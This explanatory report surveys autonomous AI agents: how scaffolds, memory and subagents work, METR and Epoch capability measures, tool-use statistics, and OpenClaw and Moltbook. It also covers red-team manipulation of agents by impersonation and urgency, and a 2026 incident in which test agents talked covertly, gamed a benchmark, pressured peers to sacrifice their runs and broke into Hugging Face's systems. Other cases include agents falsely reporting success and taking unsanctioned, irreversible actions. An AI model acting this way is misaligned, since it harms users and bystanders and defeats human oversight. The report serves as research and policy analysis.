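# Autonomous AI Agents on the Internet and in the Physical World: Their Rise, Their Risks and the Comparison with a New Species

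## What an AI agent is and what makes it autonomous

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. Most agents act on the internet and on ordinary computers, where they fill in forms, write and run programs, send email and buy things. A smaller number act through robots, vehicles and drones. Companies began to market agents widely at the end of 2024, and since then agents have taken on longer jobs with less supervision. Some researchers compare a growing population of agents to a new species that could rival humans. Others think agents are one more technology, which firms and governments will absorb at roughly the usual pace. Much of that disagreement depends on how the systems work and how much they can do alone.

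### From language model to agent

Nearly every current agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers make the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge body of text well. They then train it further so that its continuations become useful answers. On its own, a model can't look up a fare or open a file, because it only takes in text (and often images) and produces text.

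A fairly small amount of ordinary software, called a scaffold, turns the model into an agent. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a record of what has happened and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs some planning and a request to use one of the tools. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text.

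Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, written around the start of 2025, gives the example of an agent that plans a summer vacation for someone who likes window seats, has a peanut allergy and prefers hotels with a pool. On the first pass through the loop, the model reads the request and the stored preferences, then outputs a plan to settle the flights before the hotel and a call to a flight-search tool. The scaffold runs the search and returns a list. On the next pass, the model picks a flight and calls the booking tool, which reports that the flight is full. Nobody wrote a rule for this, but the model receives the result as more text and next outputs a search on another airline. If that airline's only good flight leaves a day later, the hotel search uses the new dates, because the new flight is now part of the record. The scaffold may or may not ask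 the traveler to approve before it pays.

AI products now routinely carry out computer tasks. OpenAI advertises that its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar, and install and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in the company's simulations. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

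A chatbot may run on the very same model, but it hands back a reply and the person does the acting. A scripted bot does act, along a path that a programmer fixed in advance. A ticket bot that clicks "buy" at a certain spot on a page fails when the page changes. A conventional factory robot is like the scripted bot in this respect, with a welding torch; it repeats a programmed movement and has no means of taking up a new goal. (Robot control models, which put a learned model in charge of the machine's movements, are eroding that distinction.)

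The word "agent" is used loosely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Scientific American that AI researchers have for decades viewed all their systems as agents, including some very simple ones. Vendors use the word for anything from a single prompt and response to a long customer-support process. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a narrower definition, software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". In such environments the same action doesn't always have the same result, as with the flight that turned out to be full. By this definition the vacation planner is an agent and the ticket bot isn't.

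### Weights, instances, memory and subagents

The model behind an AI agent can run in many places at once. Its weights are a set of files, and anyone with these files and enough computing power can run it. Each running copy is called an instance. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights, all with the same skills and flaws, and each with its own record of its job. Two instances that book trips for different travelers have no information about each other unless some software passes it between them. Stopping one instance does not affect the weights or the other instances.

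In most deployed agents, running the model does not change the weights either. What an instance learns during a job is kept in the text that the scaffold feeds back to it, and a model can take in only so much text at once. For longer work the scaffold adds a memory, usually files in which one instance writes notes that a later instance reads. The preference for window seats would be one of these notes. So an agent that seems to persist for weeks, as always-on personal agents do, may be a long series of instances that share weights and files.

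An instance can also start other instances, called subagents, and give them smaller goals. One might search for flights while another checks restaurants for peanuts, and the instance that started them combines the results. The traveler may see only the final report. The number of agents therefore depends on what is counted, since a single system can have one set of weights, a thousand instances and a dozen ongoing jobs at the same time.

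### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person approving the step. It comes in degrees and depends more on the whole setup than on the model. The same vacation planner can be set to ask for approval before every click, only before payment, or never. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face divide autonomy into five levels by how much the model's output controls what the program does. The travel examples in the table are this report's additions to their scheme.

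| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Travel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | Everything | Summarizes hotel reviews |
| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | How each path works | Sends a message to "refunds" or "date changes" |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do | Turns "next Friday, cheap" into a flight search |
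| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to go on | Which functions exist | Books the whole trip |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | Nothing by default | Writes its own program to compare fares |

They argue that risk to people grows with each level down this table, because people give up more control. They considered how increasing autonomy affects fourteen values, from accuracy to truthfulness. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level, since language models produce false statements that look correct. Autonomy makes these risks worse. In a tool call, an error about the hotel leads to one bad search, but in a multi-step agent it carries into the steps that follow. Harmless-looking actions can also combine into a harmful sequence that no one had thought to forbid. They see security risk rising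 sharply at the last level. Up to that point, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open routes its developers never foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues grant that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, can also grow with autonomy. But they find no clear benefit in *full* autonomy and conclude that developers should stop short of it. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, but people compared the different warning systems and discovered the mistake.

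Mitchell and colleagues also discuss some opposing views, for instance that fully autonomous systems would teach us about human intelligence or help with problems like climate change and hunger. These aren't the strongest objections, because one can accept the benefits and still want a person in control, as Mitchell and colleagues argue.

A better reply is to criticize the scale. The paper describes the top level first as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints" and then, in the table of levels, as creating and executing new code. In practice, an agent can fit the second description without fitting the first. A coding agent on a machine with no network connection can write and run programs but do little damage. A multi-step agent with a short, fixed list of tools can empty a bank account if one of those tools gives it access, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves use a drained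 bank account as an example of what flexible agents might do. An agent's access and whether anyone can undo its actions seem to matter more than who wrote the code. Agents that write and run code are also now ordinary commercial products, so under the broader description the paper's recommendation has already been overtaken.

Human approval only protects people who read what they approve. Someone who confirms two hundred steps a day probably doesn't, and might be safer with three well-chosen checkpoints.

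I think of the surviving claim as the modest one.

If an agent and its access stay the same, removing a checkpoint removes a chance to catch a mistake. But a system at a higher level of autonomy is not necessarily riskier than a different system at a lower level. Mitchell and colleagues support their ranking with a review of research, product descriptions and news articles, but they don't count failures at each level.

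### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do unaided is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures task difficulty by human working time, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

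METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent then gets six runs at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is one half. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), which is much shorter than the 50% horizon if the curve is shallow.

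Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026, which had time horizons of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate (with a range of 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours at 80%. METR judged that the companies' internal models probably reached 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. The eightfold gap between the public models' two horizons corresponds to a logistic curve with a slope, b, of about two thirds. On that curve, an agent would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of less than half an hour. These shorter horizons matter more than the 50% figure for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised.

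Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The twelve-hour horizon about a year later is well ahead of that pace, even at the low end of the range. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating also makes long horizons harder to measure. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

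METR's answer was to add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update of November 20, 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Judgment lags behind. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) saw a similar split in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. It was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic had the chance to edit that summary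 before METR signed off on it.)

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis also assumes that equally skilled people attempted the easy and the hard tasks, and an error there could still affect the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive.

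The more serious doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

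METR would predict some of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, like work for a new contractor, whereas most jobs depend on context and on other people. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Naam is also testing extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements. Still, these differences may not fully explain a factor of 30 or 40, and it seems unwise to conclude from a 12-hour horizon that an agent can be left alone to do a day's office work.

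Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this more directly by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure, because every one of those pieces of work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study. This is the compounding error that Mitchell and colleagues worry about, and a person who checked the setup halfway through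 would probably have caught it.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In the October round, the models had done better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. Epoch had already dropped basic charts from the test before the October results because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that task.

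## How software agents are put to work on the internet

Companies and individuals already give AI agents mailboxes, logged-in browsers and payment details, even though the best models still fail at much ordinary office work. The table shows what access agents typically get and how people check their work. Owners can loosen or tighten these arrangements.

| Form | Who starts it | Accounts and money | When a person looks |
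|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | A developer, with a typed request | The developer's files and command line; it spends mainly on computing | At commands that need approval, then at the finished code |
| Browser agent | A user who wants something found, booked or bought | Sites where the user is logged in, with any saved card | Before payment, if the product asks |
| Company workflow agent | An event such as a customer's message, under rules that staff set | A few company systems, sometimes including refunds | After a handful of steps, or when a case falls outside the rules |
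| Always-on personal agent | Its owner once, then a timer or an incoming message | Email, calendar, files, chat, sometimes banking | When the agent sends a message or the owner happens to check |
| Team of agents | A person or another agent | Whatever access the operator grants the team | Mostly at the combined result |

### From coding agents to always-on assistants

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites an index of 67 deployed agent systems, about three quarters of which specialized in software engineering or computer use. Developers who use Anthropic's Claude Code can permit or block particular tools in a settings file, and one mode skips all permission requests. Agents often have broad access, and they have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records by mistake.

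A browser agent can work in a browser where its user has already logged in, which gives it access to paywalled articles, order histories and anything else the user's account opens. Companies are more cautious with agents in their own workflows. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

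The best-known always-on personal agent is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that connects a model of the owner's choice to chat apps, files and a command line. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it runs. Text files hold the agent's personality, instructions and memory, and the agent can edit all of them. Every 30 minutes by default, a "heartbeat" prompts the model to go through a checklist for anything that needs attention. Other tasks are scheduled to start at set times. On a personal computer, an OpenClaw agent can by default access every local file, password and service, and it can act while its owner is asleep.

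OpenClaw began as a weekend project by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. In February 2026, Steinberger announced a move to OpenAI and said that a foundation would take over the project. When the foundation launched, the project reported 4.5 million new agents, or "claws", a week, though many of them may not run for long. Version 2.0 came out around the start of September with changes to memory, security and collaboration, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

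Large companies now sell agents that keep working over time. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on September 29, 2026, and *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares them to OpenClaw and Meta's Muse. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes the experience of the journalist Casey Newton, an early tester. Newton's Dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with the calendar and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped to fill in an insurance form by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Even these ordinary tasks require access to most of a person's working life.

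There is less evidence about large teams of agents. Google and Microsoft both offer software that lets agents coordinate with little human involvement. In a much smaller case, Shapira and colleagues told two agents to reply to each other's messages but set no end point. The exchange went on for at least nine days, and the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. In a larger team, agents running on the same model would also share that model's flaws.

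### Tools that read and tools that act

Nobody has a census of agents at work, so Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, counted their tools instead. Many developers publish tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released in November 2024. Under this standard, a small program called a server offers one or more tools, such as "search this database" or "send an email", in a format that any compatible agent can use.

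Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the Smithery registry for servers published up to February 2026. He used a language model to filter 73,338 candidates down to 19,388 genuine servers, which offered 177,436 tools in total. The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools only read, reasoning tools analyze or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or moving money. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 81%.

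About half of the published tools (50.6%) are perception tools, which only read, while 36.0% are action tools and 13.4% are reasoning tools. Action tools account for most downloads (64.8%), followed by perception tools (31.7%) and reasoning tools (3.3%). The share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies.

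Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. These tools are harder to supervise than narrow ones. An owner can easily decide whether an agent should have a "transfer cryptocurrency" tool, but an agent with a "click" tool might use it to make the same transfer or to open a recipe.

I would trust the direction of this trend more than its size.

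Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations, which may never be used. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser server with twenty tools for clicking and typing counts twenty times as much as a search server with one tool. The share of downloads going to general-purpose tools rose as well, but only from 41% to 50%. Download counts also wouldn't show whether a typical agent reads a hundred pages for each form it submits, as it might.

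Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of these tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support jobs where errors have medium stakes, but finance is the exception. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This growth matters for ordinary shopping and for any agent that might one day pay its own running costs. Agents also increasingly help to write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

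### Agents of Chaos

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested what agents do when strangers talk to them, using six OpenClaw agents on two servers of the chat service Discord. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine with persistent storage, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and was supposed to be in charge of it.

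For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. They counted at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven cases. These numbers are not failure rates, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to show that a weakness exists.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent, called Ash, told it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. Under continued pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, then approved again when Ash asked a second time, and Ash wiped its local email setup.

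This destroyed the agent's access to its mail and left the secret where it was. Ash reported that it had deleted the password, but its owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. The owner then had to reinstall the email system by hand. ("You broke my toy," the owner wrote.)

In the other case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and got past the agent's identity check after several people had tried and failed. Ash then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, personality and records of the people it dealt with. It also accepted a new name and gave the impostor administrative control.

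One way to tell a mistake from manipulation is to ask whether an honest person could have caused the same harm by making the same request. This works better than checking whether an outsider was involved, because the researcher who wanted the email deleted was also an outsider. Someone who regretted sending a password might ask an agent to delete it and approve a drastic fix without understanding it, so the email case was mostly a mistake. An honest person wouldn't claim to own someone else's agent, so impersonating the owner is manipulation.

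Reliable proof of identity would have stopped the impostor, but it would not have helped with the mailbox, because the researcher never pretended to be the owner. In that case, it would have helped to let only the owner approve irreversible steps and to check whether the step had worked.

Other cases can also be divided into mistakes and manipulation. When asked to monitor a file, Ash mistakenly started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that setup was complete. Another researcher manipulated an agent by pretending a request was urgent, and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Some cases involve both. Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them used this error to extract larger and larger concessions, until Ash agreed to leave the server.

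The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused to forge an email's sender, however the researcher reframed the request. In another case, two agents discussed a researcher's requests without being told to. Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern of manipulation, and they agreed on a more cautious policy.

OpenClaw was only a few months old and full of bugs, so later versions may well do better on some of these tests. But other AI systems have also falsely reported success. OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Shapira and colleagues think one weakness has a more fundamental cause than immature software. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, with no reliable marker of which to obey.

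The agents were less autonomous than the setup allowed. People initiated most actions, and the agents rarely used heartbeats to pursue a plan over time. Even an agent told to act autonomously tended to ask for more instructions.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

This finding helps in judging Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026 for agents only. Within days, the site had posts about machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

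The site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz then found that the site's database was unprotected, and the records showed about 17,000 people behind those accounts, an average of 88 agents each. Most of the accounts never posted or commented. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to October 6, 2026, and found that they came from only about 185,000 agents. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

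Even the active accounts involved people, who could write an agent's personality file and leave the agent running, prompt it to make a particular post, or post through its account directly. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) calls the first arrangement "delegated agency" because the agent acts continuously within limits that a person has written.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these influences by timing. OpenClaw agents on the site normally woke every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. A value of zero means perfectly even spacing. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts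 with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. Suppose an agent runs on a schedule and posts at random on a fraction p of its runs. Its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), which falls below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of them. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and is classed as unclear. Technical failures also make timing irregular, and Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for two weeks would score about 1.02 and be classed as human-influenced.

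Li checked the method mainly against the restart, when every agent's owner had to log it in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were watching the irregular accounts. But Li also reports a high autonomous share over the first few days after the restart, and attributes it to those agents needing no manual reconfiguration. That contradicts the first explanation, which depends on owners having to log their agents in.

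Li's evidence about the famous stories is stronger. None of the six viral themes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. One, the habit of writing about "my human", came from wording in the site's instructions to agents. Separately, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. So Moltbook is poor evidence that agents spontaneously start religions. The exact division between human and agent activity remains unknown, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that public traces alone can't determine it.

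Agents on the site also rarely had long exchanges. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. De Marzo and colleagues found that discussions grew wider but not deeper, typically reaching a maximum depth of three replies. But they also found that a few posts drew most of the comments, as on human sites, and that interest in a post faded at a similar rate.

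What an agent reads there may matter more to its owner than who wrote it. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and labeled 18.28% harmful. Most of these were only manipulative in tone, a category that 10a Labs acknowledges may be too broad. But 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of the total, were explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or to get agents to run harmful commands. These appeared among ordinary discussions of tools and trading. An agent that checks such a site every few hours will come across some of them, possibly when no person is watching.

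### Whether websites should let agents in

Moltbook's operators want agents as visitors, but many large websites try to keep them out. For years, sites posted a file listing pages that automated programs should avoid, and they blocked programs they could recognize by their speed or software. An agent in an ordinary browser looks much more like a customer. Sites have responded with new tests, terms of service that forbid automated access, and lawsuits. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, a preliminary injunction suggested that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from the user. In March 2026, a court temporarily allowed the agent to continue.

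Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a person who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They reason that the agent needs no new right because, like a browser, it is a means of exercising a right the user already has. The agent would have to identify itself and prove that a user has authorized it, and existing login standards could be extended to do this. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent would only need to prove that someone authorized it. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harm and by the least restrictive means.

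They think the benefits could be large. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges or cancel subscriptions for people who can't afford an assistant or a lawyer. It could also help people leave a platform that relies on switching being too much trouble.

One could object that a streaming service may stop customers from sharing a login with a friend, so it should also be free to exclude an agent. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something the friend would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent gets no private benefit and was never a potential customer. That is true of the software but not always of the company behind it. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which would give it an interest in what the user buys. A shop might reasonably treat such an agent as a rival's salesperson.

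Platforms also worry about cost. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate twenty times the traffic of a human user. The proposal would allow limits where agents actually strain a site. It would also let sites keep blocking programs that collect training data for AI models. At their peak in 2025, these programs produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users. Identification should make it easier to tell them apart from users' agents, provided that the collectors can't obtain false credentials.

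Lost advertising is a harder problem, because an agent may never display an advertisement or be influenced by one. Pattison and colleagues compare this to ad blockers, which are legal, and suggest that agents could instead make tiny payments for each page. That might work, but publishers would lose the advertising before they knew whether the payments would follow. The proposal allows temporary restrictions based on cost, which small publishers would probably need.

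Another worry is that agents will crowd people out. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began creating and editing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers flagged it and banned it after it identified itself as an AI. One such agent is a nuisance, but hundreds could exhaust the volunteers who check their work. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban and would also let support groups and other human forums exclude agents.

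Their reply to the safety objection is less convincing. They say they are defending agents that act within a user's instructions and carry proper credentials, and do not want fully autonomous ones. But credentials establish whom an agent works for, not whose instructions it is following at a given moment. An agent that obeys a malicious post still has its owner's valid login, and so does one that wipes a mailbox by mistake.

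Their own principles allow a stricter answer, since safety test results count as evidence of concrete risk under them. A bank could therefore cite *Agents of Chaos* as a reason to let agents read statements but require the customer to confirm each transfer. Stein suggests something similar for large payments and legal registrations. The confirmation request works best if it goes directly to the customer, not through the agent.

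## When agents act beyond their instructions

A bank that asks customers to confirm each transfer relies on agents using the route where that request appears, but agents sometimes use another. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), relayed a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant modified the gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

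These actions were unsanctioned, meaning that neither the developer nor the user asked for or permitted them. They differ from errors, such as booking Tuesday when the user wanted Thursday, because the assistant did its job, but in a way nobody had allowed. They also differ from misuse, in which a person chooses the harm, for example by telling the assistant to remove a rival from the list. Nothing in the report suggests that the assistant had hostile intent and wanted to hurt the other customer, who was just in its way.

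In practice, whether an action counts as unsanctioned depends on what people would have permitted if they had thought about it, since few users tell a booking assistant to leave the waiting list alone. The definition also covers harmless surprises, such as the coordination protocol that two agents designed in *Agents of Chaos*, so readers can infer little about how bad an action was from the fact that it was unsanctioned.

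Journalists often call any agent that does such things "rogue". *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, perhaps endangering whole societies, the human species or the biosphere. The definition depends on what a system could do, whatever its motive, so it could include a powerful system that had never misbehaved or one that a malicious person had instructed to do harm. It would not include the gym assistant. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to a catastrophe, but one was large enough to change how some researchers think about the risk.

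### The test behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while they were supposed to be taking a test. Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' messages and records.

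The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names a program and one weakness in it, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. It launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each supposedly isolated from the others, and some ran for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

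Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the weakness named in the task, which was an oversight. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget kept looking for other ways to pass.

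Many of them looked in the same place, an internal service that the agents shared for installing software. There they could notice one another and, with some improvisation, exchange messages. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents, a minority of those OpenAI had launched, had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. This growth has since inspired a mathematical model of agent populations.

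The July agents' behavior had begun to develop earlier, during training. On May 12, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company thinks the habit generalized from other training in which agents were supposed to work together.

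### An attack based on a mistake

Within hours of the first message on the July board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the named weakness. If they had simply submitted these flags, they could have achieved perfect scores. But some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent the following days trying to fool an examiner that didn't exist. ("Concluded" is shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning. One can follow the events without deciding whether they have beliefs.)

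The agents went to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs or clues about the scorer. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents used these and previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

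### How the agents divided the work

Some agents looked for credentials, others looked for flaws, and others mostly coordinated. The most active coordinator in the days before the attack was an agent that had arrived about ten hours after the message board began. It had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget, so the older agent sent it a file of findings to continue from. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it, sometimes through several intermediaries.

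The agents also developed conventions. They used words like HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering with shared tools. One agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later a different agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea, and this time other agents adopted it. After an agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began signing their important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day.

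The agents' work was messier than this summary suggests. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Another proposed a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another's programs were blocking its work queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. Still, Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone.

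### Agents that risked their own tasks

The group could learn some of what it wanted to know only through experiments that might ruin the run of the agent that tried them. An agent might have to break its own task to see how the test system responded, or rig its submission to report back on the scoring. The coordinator assigned recruiters to look for volunteers, and they focused on agents with little budget left. They also pressed agents that had already seen the correct flag. The group called such agents "poisoned" because it assumed that the scorer would disqualify them.

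One such agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to honor its commitment, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others. The agent seems to have then run the experiment. Another hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but concluded "Sacrifice rational." In an earlier experiment, an agent tried to force its system to reset, and the others never heard from it again. They waited about ten minutes, decided that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

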